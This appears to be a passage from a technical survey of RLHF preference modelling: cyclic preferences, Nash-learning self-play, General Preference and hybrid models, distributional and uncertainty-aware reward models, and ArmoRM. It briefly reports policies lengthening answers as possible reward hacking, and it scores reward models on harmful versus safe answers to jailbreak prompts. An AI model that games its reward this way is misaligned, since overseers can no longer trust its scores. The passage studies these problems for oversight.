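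The answer can also depend on which response comes first. Most language models process text from left to right, so the model reads the second response in light of the first but not the other way round. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shuffling the order during training reduces the effect, but the output stays highly asymmetric. The paper doesn't report how large the asymmetry is.

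Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to response a when a comes first, and a 45% probability to response b when b comes first. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong. An overseer can therefore test the model without any human labels by swapping the two responses. Averaging the two orders puts the probability for a at 62.5%, but doubles the computation.

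### Training a policy as a game

A policy can't maximize P(a ≻ b) until something supplies b. IPO uses a fixed opponent, and in the three-annotator cycle the choice of opponent decides which response wins. Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that does well against every opponent. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′, averaged over the responses of both. The goal is

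π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all π′.

This describes a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are at a Nash equilibrium if neither could do better by changing only its own policy. Both choose from the same policies, so neither has an advantage at equilibrium, and π* wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

In the three-annotator cycle, the equilibrium is an even mixture. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that the policy gives A, B and C. Against an opponent that always answers A, its win rate is

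p/2 + q/3 + 2r/3,

which reaches 1/2 only if r is at least as large as q. An opponent that always answers B requires p ≥ r, and one that always answers C requires q ≥ p. All three conditions hold only if p = q = r = 1/3. The even mixture wins exactly half the time whatever the opponent does, while a policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gave C.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that training doesn't need two players. If two identical policies learn by the same rule in a symmetric game, they receive the same updates and stay identical, so one can replace both. Their method has a single policy produce several responses and rewards each with the share of the others it beats. If people's preferences follow a true reward, the equilibrium is the best policy for that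 reward, so nothing is lost in principle by using the game. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, some with circular preferences pooled from several groups. On those, training with a reward model always ended in one fixed behaviour, while self-play consistently found the equilibrium mixture of behaviours.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the idea to language models. In each round, the policy moves toward

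π_new(a) ∝ π(a) e^(ηP(a ≻ π)),

where P(a ≻ π) is a's average win rate against the current policy's own responses and η sets the step size. Their judge was PairRM, a pairwise model with only 0.4 billion parameters. With it, they raised the length-adjusted win rates of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval by more than 11 points, to 28.5% and 38.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO or IPO with the same judge tended to lower scores on other benchmarks, which didn't happen with self-play. These are 2024 results and far below what current models achieve, but they show that a very small judge can steer a much larger policy. An overseer of such a policy should examine the judge first. *S-SPPO*, a later variant, addresses one weakness there. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes the judge's margins of victory as uncalibrated and adjusts them for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses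 are.

The guarantees for self-play generally concern the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers normally release the last one. These can differ in the three-annotator cycle. If the policy gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then C has the highest win rate, 53%, because it usually beats A, the most common answer. The update makes C more common, which raises B's win rate, and as B becomes more common, A's win rate rises. The policy circles the even mixture, and each exact update takes it slightly farther away, as measured by KL divergence. Nash-MD, one of Munos and colleagues' algorithms, avoids this by using an opponent partway between the current policy and the starting model. They prove that its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with a drift penalty, in the idealized case where the policy can set each response's probability separately.

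Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a version of Nash learning in which preferences are nearly consistent with some set of scores. The first step gives almost the same policy as RLHF with an ordinary reward equal to each response's average preference over the starting model's responses. The cyclic part of people's preferences begins to affect the policy in the second step, and later steps change little. So a developer who stops after one step has, in effect, trained on a score. Koriyama and Liang also question the goal of Nash learning, since a policy that prepares for the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic for fine-tuning.

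### What a mixed policy reveals

Liu and colleagues prove when the equilibrium is a mixture of responses. If no pair of responses is tied and the penalty for drift is close to zero, the policy settles on one response exactly when majorities prefer it to each of the others. Otherwise, it mixes at least three responses.

Under these conditions, a mixed equilibrium shows that the preference model's majorities contain a cycle. Every response loses to some other, so an overseer who starts at any response and keeps moving to one that beats it must eventually return to a response already visited. But a cycle can exist without a mixed equilibrium. In the earlier example, where a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle, the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth response, so its answers don't reveal the cycle.

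A response's share of the mixture doesn't measure its popularity either. The table uses the earlier cycle, in which 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 41% |
| B | 50% | 18% |
| C | 43% | 41% |

C has the lowest win rate, so a reward model would rank it last, but the policy gives C as often as it gives A. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. B's share is small because the margin between A and C is small. An overseer who read these shares as levels of support would wrongly rank C above B.

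In practice the conditions rarely hold exactly. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also produces mixtures, and so does ordinary RLHF. In the three-annotator cycle, RLHF leaves the starting model's proportions unchanged, so if that model gave each response a third of the time, RLHF and Nash learning would end with the same policy. An overseer who sees varied answers therefore needs the preference model to find out whether a cycle caused them.

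Munos and colleagues regard mixing as a better fit to diverse preferences, partly because it is stable. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry score gives one response every time, and switches entirely to another if the smallest group becomes slightly larger than the other two.

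The advantage disappears when there are only two responses. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with a population split evenly between two options, where a small error in the reward model can make the policy always choose the same one. But a pairwise model that estimates 51% instead of 50% has the same effect, because one option then beats the other. With an exact tie, every mixture is an equilibrium, including policies that ignore half the population. In the student-aid example, 80% of judgments favour leaving the grant out, so Nash learning would leave it out too.

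Liu and colleagues argue that mixtures should be normal because a response that beats every other becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three labelers and n responses, the probability that such a response exists falls roughly as 1/√n. The result uses the same Luce model as their theorem on cycles, so it too describes the votes of small panels better than the preferences of a whole population.

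### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to represent cycles without reading every pair. It reads each response once and returns an embedding, here a short list of numbers. In two dimensions, with a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), the log odds that a beats b are

s(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

With more dimensions, the model sums this expression over successive pairs of coordinates. The formula is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping a and b changes only the sign, so the order of presentation can't matter. Comparing a hundred responses takes a hundred readings, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

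The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response's first coordinate is a score r and its second is 1, so the formula becomes r(a) − r(b).

To represent a cycle, the model can place responses around a circle. For embeddings of length 1, the formula equals the sine of the angle from a to b, counterclockwise, which the model multiplies by a scale that depends on the prompt. Put A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, and set the scale to 0.8. Each response is then 120° ahead of the one that beats it, and the log odds are

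0.8 × sin 120° = 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.69,

which is a probability of 2/3. One circle reproduces the whole three-annotator cycle. Responses bunched along a short arc behave almost like scores on a line, because the sine of a small angle is nearly proportional to the angle.

In principle, ten dimensions can reproduce any set of log odds among ten responses. The trained versions had between two and eight.

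Zhang and colleagues first tested the General Preference Model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In each cycle, A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third or on one of the first two. The model predicted 100% of the comparisons in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. Scalar scores can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so no scalar model could get more than 67%, though the paper likens the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing.

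This test shows that the model can learn cycles when the data contain them, but the researchers created those cycles by switching criteria, so the result isn't evidence that people's preferences are circular. The datasets were also small, with 216 to 363 instances, and the test used new comparison pairs from the same data the models had trained on for 50 epochs.

On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, the gain was large for a small model and slight for a larger one.

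| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | Huang and colleagues |

When Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model, the Bradley–Terry model improved, which removed most of the General Preference Model's advantage at 2 billion parameters. Each figure for the General Preference Model is also the best of several embedding sizes, which favours it slightly. Most RewardBench items are pairs of responses with a fixed correct choice, so a scalar model could in principle score perfectly. Any gain there must come from something other than representing cycles, perhaps the extra numbers per response or the prompt-dependent scale.

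Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train policies, with two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds each. In all 12 comparisons, the policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval. Their answers were also longer, in one case by 65%, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons their length-controlled win rates were lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may capture the value of comprehensive answers, while Huang and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in the length of such answers. The results fit either account, but it is not clear that the General Preference Model made the answers better, because its advantage usually reversed after a correction for length.

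### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The 2026 Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, from Huang and colleagues, adds a score to the circular representation:

s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a, b),

where c is a General Preference Model. This follows the split into transitive and cyclic components, with a separate output of the network for each.

Their reason is that the earlier General Preference Model, in two dimensions, can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats all three. In this model, D can beat only responses less than 180° ahead of it, so A, B and C would have to lie within one half of the circle, but a cycle has to go all the way round it.

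With four dimensions, the model can represent both the cycle and D's advantage by using a separate plane for each. Huang and colleagues also state that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle prevents the model from representing D as the winner, but their proof doesn't quite establish this. They place the cycle's responses at the same angles in every plane and show that D then can't beat them all. But the same cycle, with the same probabilities, also fits into a single plane, which leaves another free for D. Their argument shows that a model can learn an arrangement in which no response can beat all those in the cycle, and the firm limit applies to two dimensions.

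A separate score is a simple solution. If c is at most 0.8 and D's score is 1.5 higher than the others', D beats each of them with log odds of at least 0.7, or at least about 67% of the time, wherever they lie on the circle. On constructed data in which one item beats every member of a cycle, the hybrid learned faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and reached higher accuracy.

The gains on ordinary data are small. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses, the hybrid averaged 57.6 with Gemma 2B, 1.23 points above the best alternative, and 71.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 points above. Removing parts of the design changed the average by similar amounts, and in three cases the simplified model scored higher. Huang and colleagues emphasize the benchmark's Ties category, where each question has several equally good answers. The percentages reported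 for that category are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the hybrid's lead over the best alternative would be one question with either base model.

Their training method provides indirect evidence about how much the cyclic part contributes. It is a form of self-play that changes the weights of the two parts between rounds:

| Round | Weight of the score | Weight of the cyclic part |
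|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the policy's length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 41.9%. Constant, equal weights gave 40.6%, the same as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and a schedule that began with the cyclic part alone gave 38.7%. Huang and colleagues compare this to a curriculum in which the policy learns general quality before finer distinctions. A simpler reading is that the score provides most of the useful signal, since the cyclic part stayed below half its full weight in the best run.

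### Can an overseer read the cyclic part?

An overseer of a scalar model has no direct measure of how circular the preferences are on a given prompt. A separate cyclic output provides only an imperfect one, because it can include part of the ranking. The output is purely cyclic only if each response's cyclic values against the others average to zero, which is guaranteed if the model's embeddings average to zero. In a trained two-dimensional version, Huang and colleagues found an average embedding of about (0.13, −0.51), which is 0.53 from the centre of a circle of radius 1. Depending on its position, a response can therefore gain or lose, on average, up to about half of the largest possible cyclic value. Because some of the ranking is in the cyclic output, an overseer who read only the scores could get the order of responses wrong.

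An overseer can repair this without the hybrid design by taking the row averages of the log odds as the transitive part, as in the earlier decomposition. This works on the output of any pairwise model. Koriyama and Liang offer another summary, the largest error on any pair when the scores are chosen to make that error as small as possible. It is zero under Bradley–Terry, 0.69 in the three-annotator cycle, and 0.4 in the earlier example that had a cyclic component but no Condorcet cycle. They note that it is hard to compute exactly for large sets.

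Both measures describe the model's preferences, which may differ from those of the people whose judgments it was trained on. If the model was trained on only one pair of responses per prompt, any cycle it predicts among three responses is extrapolated from comparisons on other prompts. Only new human judgments of all three pairs can confirm the cycle.

Explaining why preferences form a cycle is harder than detecting one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each pair of dimensions can capture an aspect such as helpfulness, correctness or style, which the model discovers without labels. Their benchmark results don't test this. The individual coordinates can't have fixed meanings, because rotating every response by the same angle changes all the coordinates but not the preferences, which depend only on the angles between responses. An overseer can see that C sits 120° from A but has to read the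 responses to guess what the angle represents, and the guess may not hold for another prompt. The cyclic part could be useful for detecting cycles, but it is about as hard to interpret as a single score.

### Who disagreed, and why

Even a perfect pairwise model keeps only the pooled probabilities, which can't distinguish indifference from opposed camps. Cycles are ambiguous in the same way, as the three types of people in the example from Munos and colleagues show. One type always prefers A to B, another always prefers B to C, and the last always prefers C to A. On the other two pairs, each type chooses at random. With equal numbers of each, the majority on every pair is

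1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

exactly as with three annotators who hold complete, opposed rankings. The tables are identical, so the equilibrium policy is an even mixture for both populations.

The difference matters to the people who receive the answers. If the policy answers A, two of the three annotators with complete rankings would have preferred C. In the other population, only one third of people firmly prefer C to A, and the rest have no settled preference between the two. A developer might reasonably accept the even mixture in one case and offer different users different answers in the other, but cannot tell which case applies from any pairwise model of the pooled votes.

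A scalar model may be enough if developers give it the missing information as an extra input, such as a code for the annotator or the criterion behind each judgment. In the cyclic datasets that Zhang and colleagues built, every comparison follows the ratings on one criterion, and ratings on a single criterion always put the responses in order. A scalar reward model that received the criterion could in principle get every comparison right, and an overseer could see from its scores which criteria conflict.

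## Distributional reward models

If nobody recorded who judged or by what criterion, developers can't give a reward model that information. A distributional reward model partly compensates by assigning each response a distribution of possible scores, which should be wide where hidden context changes people's judgments and narrow where it doesn't. Distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, learns these distributions from ordinary comparisons.

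### Learning a spread from comparisons

Their mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It predicts a comparison from the chance that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b:

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

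loss = −log Φ((μ(w) − μ(l)) / √(σ(w)² + σ(l)²)).

The square root is the combined spread of the two responses. If the means differ by 1, the model predicts that a wins 84% of the time when the combined spread is 1, and 69% when it is 2. A scalar model can lower its prediction from 84% to 69% only by moving the scores closer together.

The categorical model doesn't assume a normal distribution. It divides each response's probability among n evenly spaced scores, u₁ to uₙ (ten in the experiments), and its loss is

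loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | w) p(uⱼ | l) h(i, j),

where h(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is again the chance that the winner's random score is the higher one.

In the mean-and-variance model, an even vote between two responses implies equal means but doesn't show how wide their spreads are, because equal means predict a 50% split whatever the spreads. Comparisons with a third response can reveal a difference in spread. Suppose A and B split the vote evenly, but A beats C 84% of the time and B beats C only 69% of the time. Since A and B have equal means, C's mean is equally far below both, and only a wider spread for B explains its lower win rate. If C's mean is 1 lower and C has no spread, σ is 1 for A and 2 for B. No scalar scores fit these figures, because A and B would need equal scores and would then beat C equally often.

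Three responses still don't fully determine the spreads, because part of the spread could belong to C. There are three preference probabilities but four unknowns (two differences between means and three spreads, less one because the unit is arbitrary). With four responses, there are six probabilities and six unknowns. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so a trained model has to infer most spreads from patterns across other prompts.

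*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons can't determine the unit in which means and spreads are measured, because multiplying all of them by the same number changes no prediction. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the unit could also differ between prompts. A spread of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first prompt is more divisive.

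One method adds two labels, called anchors, to the comparison data. They record whether a response is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. In simulations where the true values were known, a model trained with anchors recovered both means and spreads, while a model trained on comparisons alone did not.

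On real preference data, the means and spreads learned without anchors were strongly correlated, so the spreads added little information. Anchors weakened the correlation and made the reward models more accurate. However, the anchors came from another reward model or from language-model judges, with one automatic score per response. The resulting spread may therefore partly measure how hard that score was to predict rather than how much people disagree.

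### Shape and independence

A normal distribution is symmetric and has one peak, so the mean-and-variance model represents two opposed camps as one broad hump between them. Symmetry also means that the response favoured by most judgments gets the higher mean. In the student-aid example, the utility of the grant information has a true mean of 1.2 and standard deviation of 4.4. A normal distribution with those values would predict that 61% of judgments favour the information, but only 20% do. To fit the judgments, the model has to put the information's mean below that of the alternative. An overseer may be able to tell from the spread that people disagree, but the estimated mean still gets the average benefit wrong.

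The categorical model could represent the true distribution in this example, but the vote isn't enough to identify it, because many other distributions also predict 20%.

Both models assume that the two scores in a comparison vary independently. In reality, one annotator judges both responses, and someone who likes long answers will tend to score two long answers highly. If the scores have correlation ρ, the combined spread is

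√(σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b)).

Suppose the scores of two responses are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by 1. The response with the higher mean would win 76% of the time if the scores are independent and 84% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. A model that assumes independence would fit the higher win rate with smaller standard deviations or a larger difference in means.

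Independence also limits which cycles the models can represent. The mean-and-variance model can't represent any Condorcet cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins the majority. The categorical model can represent some. For example, if A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, all with equal probability, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But with three independent distributions, the three majorities can't all exceed about 62%, so even the categorical model can't reproduce the three-annotator cycle, where each majority is 2/3.

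### Detecting mixed criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the effect of hidden context on a dataset with a version of r², the statistic that measures how much variation a regression explains:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + average variance of a's scores).

Var[μ(a)] is the variance of the mean scores across responses. An r² of 1 means that the prompt and response explain all the variation in scores, and 1 − r² is the model's estimate of the share due to hidden context. In the example with A, B and C, the means are 0, 0 and −1 and the spreads are 1, 2 and 0, so r² is 0.22/(0.22 + 1.67), or 0.12.

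They tested the measure on their relabelled version of HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The reward models were based on Llama 2 7B.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both kinds of model, so the spreads reflected the conflict without any label for it. An overseer would find r² hard to use alone. No fixed threshold works, because 0.53 goes with mixed criteria in one column and a single criterion in the other. The researchers could see a drop because they also had the separated labels, which someone investigating unknown hidden context would not have. Comparisons also don't determine each prompt's zero point, and shifting the zero points changes the variance of the means.

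The same models then scored safe and harmful answers to 187 jailbreak prompts. For the distributional models, the researchers ranked the answers twice, once by mean score and once by 1st percentile, the score that 99% of the distribution exceeds (μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution). All the models in the table were trained on the combined labels.

| Model and ranking | Harmful answer ranked higher | More helpful answer picked on ordinary prompts |
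|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by lowest percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by lowest percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a spread made the models safer only when the ranking used it. When responses were ranked by their means, both models did worse than the scalar model. Using the spread reduced the categorical model's failures from 60 to 25. For a prompt requesting an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign, the mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal. But the article was both helpful and harmful, so its spread was wider and its lowest percentile was lower than the refusal's.

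Ranking answers by their lowest percentile is cautious, but it penalizes answers that divide people, including those valuable to a minority. The grant information in the student-aid example would probably have a wide spread of scores, so this rule would push it down further. A developer can reasonably apply the rule to requests that may be dangerous, but applying it to every prompt would favour answers that nobody objects to.

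### Spotting divisive pairs

A falling r² indicates that a dataset contains hidden context, but an overseer also needs to know which responses to read. To identify these responses, Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on every annotator's labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

The mean-and-variance model uses graded labels. It predicts a tie when the difference between an annotator's two scores is below 0.5, a slight preference between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference above 1.5. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the actual share. The cut-offs fix the unit of the scores and make it possible to estimate a pair's combined spread even from a single pair on which annotators split evenly. If the two means are equal, a combined spread of 0.5 predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences, while a combined spread of 2 predicts 20% ties and 45%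 significant preferences, half of them in each direction. During training, the model also allows the two scores to be correlated, with a higher correlation for pairs that more annotators called a tie.

A second model, trained only on HelpSteer2, predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings of a response rather than comparing responses. Its measure of divisiveness is the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5, which is highest when half the annotators choose 1 and half choose 5.

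The table compares these models with a scalar model and with one trained with the original distributional loss. An AUROC of 0.5 means a model identifies divisive pairs no better than chance.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Original mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
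| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new models predict preferences about as accurately as the scalar one, so they can detect disagreement with little loss of accuracy. The original loss did much worse here than in the experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, where it matched a scalar model's accuracy. Fang and colleagues also found the two about equally accurate, so the original loss's low accuracy in this table may be partly due to implementation.

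A classifier with an AUROC of 0.648 can help an overseer decide what to read first. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, of which about 150 are divisive, meaning that they have significant preferences on both sides. The overseer reads the 100 pairs that the classifier rates as most divisive. If the ratings of divisive pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 30 of those 100 will be divisive, compared with 15 in a random sample. The other 120 or so divisive pairs will go unread, so a low rating doesn't show that a pair isn't divisive. On MultiPref, an AUROC of 0.615 would yield about 20 divisive pairs in 100, compared with 11 in a random sample.

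Zhang and colleagues used the rating classifier to search WildBench for divisive prompts. They applied it to answers from the five highest-ranked language models, averaged the divisiveness scores for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts (5%) with the highest averages. Some models complied and others refused on 21 of these prompts, and another eight were underspecified. Without the same check on randomly chosen prompts, these counts don't show how much the classifier improved the search. The classifier did find examples in which the benchmark rewarded one side of a real dispute, without new human ratings. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, but an overseer might prefer to keep them in a separate set to see which side a model takes.

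*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption about the distribution's shape. Its model uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, to turn random noise into a score in small steps. Repeating this 32 times for one response produces a sample of scores, which can form any number of clusters. The main version learned from ratings on 19 qualities. A version trained on comparisons needed artificial target scores, because comparisons don't supply any.

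They checked the main version against repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, its spreads were closer to the human ones than a single spread applied to every response. For correctness, the single spread was closer on two of the three measures of distance. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, and for 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two points or more. They did so for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high ratings.

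The trend is in the right direction, but false alarms are common. About 43% of the responses had ratings at least two points apart, and the figures imply that this proportion rises only to about 53% among responses with separate clusters. Some apparent false alarms may be real disagreements that happened not to show up among a handful of raters.

The samples were more useful for identifying the model's unreliable choices. On one helpfulness benchmark, the model was 80.8% accurate across all pairs and 88.1% accurate after excluding the 30% whose score distributions overlapped most. A small gap between scalar scores can also flag unreliable choices, so this result alone doesn't establish the value of a full distribution. When the model had to choose in every pair, scoring responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

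### Disagreement and model uncertainty

A wide spread may reflect annotator disagreement or model uncertainty. More data reduces model uncertainty, but it only gives a more precise measure of lasting disagreement. If 1,000 judgments of a pair split evenly, the best estimate of the preference probability is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 53%. More labels won't help in that case, and somebody has to decide what to do about the split. If four judgments split evenly, the best estimate is still 50%, but the interval runs from about 7% to 93%, so the overseer should collect more labels.

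Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread of their predicted rewards to represent only variation from hidden context, and it need not shrink even with unlimited data. Their loss does not make the spread wide on unfamiliar prompts, so a narrow spread there may be wrong.

*RewardUQ* (2026) is a framework for comparing reward models that estimate the uncertainty caused by limited training data. These models keep the Bradley–Terry assumption and put upper and lower bounds around each score. If response a's score lies between 1 and 2 and response b's lies between 0 and 0.5, the chance that people prefer a lies between 62% and 88%. With enough data, the bounds should close around a single score, even if people still disagree about which response is better.

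Other work does not clearly separate a model's confidence from disagreement between annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the variance of a model's output as a measure of its confidence, and presents multiple peaks in the same output as a way to capture disagreement. When a response splits annotators into two opposed camps, the variance is high even if the model predicts the split accurately. An overseer who reads that variance as low confidence would ask for more labels, and the variance would stay high.

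The confusion also affects training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward,

r*(a) = r(a) − λu(a),

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets its weight. The aim is to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model can't score confidently. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a similar penalty for a normal distribution of possible rewards, giving μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted reward is 1.5 if β is 1 and 0 if β is 0.25, so a policy that is freer to move faces a larger penalty.

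If σ measures model uncertainty, the penalty shrinks as developers collect more labels, and the reward for a good but unfamiliar answer can recover. More labels don't remove the penalty if σ measures disagreement among labelers, so the policy learns to avoid controversy. An overseer who sees only the adjusted reward can't tell whether uncertainty or disagreement lowered it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses quantiles, the scores below which given shares of a distribution lie. It takes the median as the reward and gives less weight in training to responses with wide prediction intervals. When it analyzes how reliable the intervals are for individual responses, it assumes that the distribution has one peak. If raters split into two opposed camps, the distribution can have two peaks, so the intervals are least dependable on some of the responses that an overseer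 most needs to find.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Its model describes each response by a list of non-negative factors and multiplies these by weights that all responses share. Randomness in the factors represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and randomness in the weights represents the model's uncertainty about what matters. The experiments show better accuracy and a weaker link between length and score, but they don't test whether either kind of randomness behaves as intended. A direct test would be to retrain the model with more labels on the same kinds of prompts. The uncertainty in the weights should fall, while the ambiguity should stay high for responses that repeated human ratings show to be divisive.

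### Who disagrees, and why

Even an accurate spread doesn't show who disagrees or why. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on an artificial problem in which each response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, a coin toss makes the utility either twice the number or zero. The learned spreads correctly widened above 0.8. The researchers note that the coin toss could stand for irrational judgments or an unrecorded variable, but the model's output would be the same in either case.

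*What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that anonymous choices alone can't show what disagreement means, so developers can't use them alone to justify either averaging disagreement away or personalizing answers. Repeated questions can establish that a difference between people is stable, but the paper adds that a stable difference may still come from an irrelevant circumstance rather than from values that deserve weight.

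Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage designers to use the spreads to rank responses more cautiously, and to read the responses with wide spreads, which can suggest why people disagree. To find out who disagrees, an overseer needs to know which judgments came from the same person, and can then use a statistical model to look for groups. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) presents such a model for panels whose members both rank and rate a list of items. The model estimates the number of groups, and each group's size, preferences and level of internal agreement. In one application, it separated most of a review panel from a single outlying reviewer whose opinions might otherwise have had too much influence on the decision.

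In the student-aid example, such a model could identify a fifth of users who consistently want the grant information, if it had several linked judgments from each user. It would not show that they have low incomes, so somebody would have to ask them or look at what else they prefer. Outliers like the reviewer also pose a risk, because a person whose judgments fit no group may be careless or may be the panel's only representative of a larger group outside it.

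## Multi-objective reward models

A wide spread of scores shows that people disagree about a response, but not what they disagree about. Annotators can supply some of this information by rating each response separately on named qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. A multi-objective reward model learns to predict these ratings, so it returns several scores per response. Developers usually combine these scores into one total to train a policy.

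| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Response 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Response 2 scores higher with equal weights, but response 1 scores higher with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety. The order switches when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.625. An overseer who sees only the totals of 0.76 and 0.62 learns that response 1 won. An overseer who also sees the separate scores learns that it won despite a safety score of 0.2. The logged weights explain the result, because response 1 gained 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 over response 2 on helpfulness and lost only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 on safety.

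### How ArmoRM works

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a well-known model of this kind, ArmoRM. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that another team had already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. ArmoRM computes 19 scores from that model's embedding of a response, h(a):

rᵢ(a) = vᵢ · h(a).

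Each vᵢ is a list of coefficients fitted by linear regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the score and the ratings. The team fitted only this last step and left the language model unchanged.

The ratings came from eight datasets. In one, people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In another, GPT-4 rated responses for qualities including truthfulness and honesty. Other datasets covered safety and computer code. The team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. No response had all 19 ratings, so the regression skipped the missing ones.

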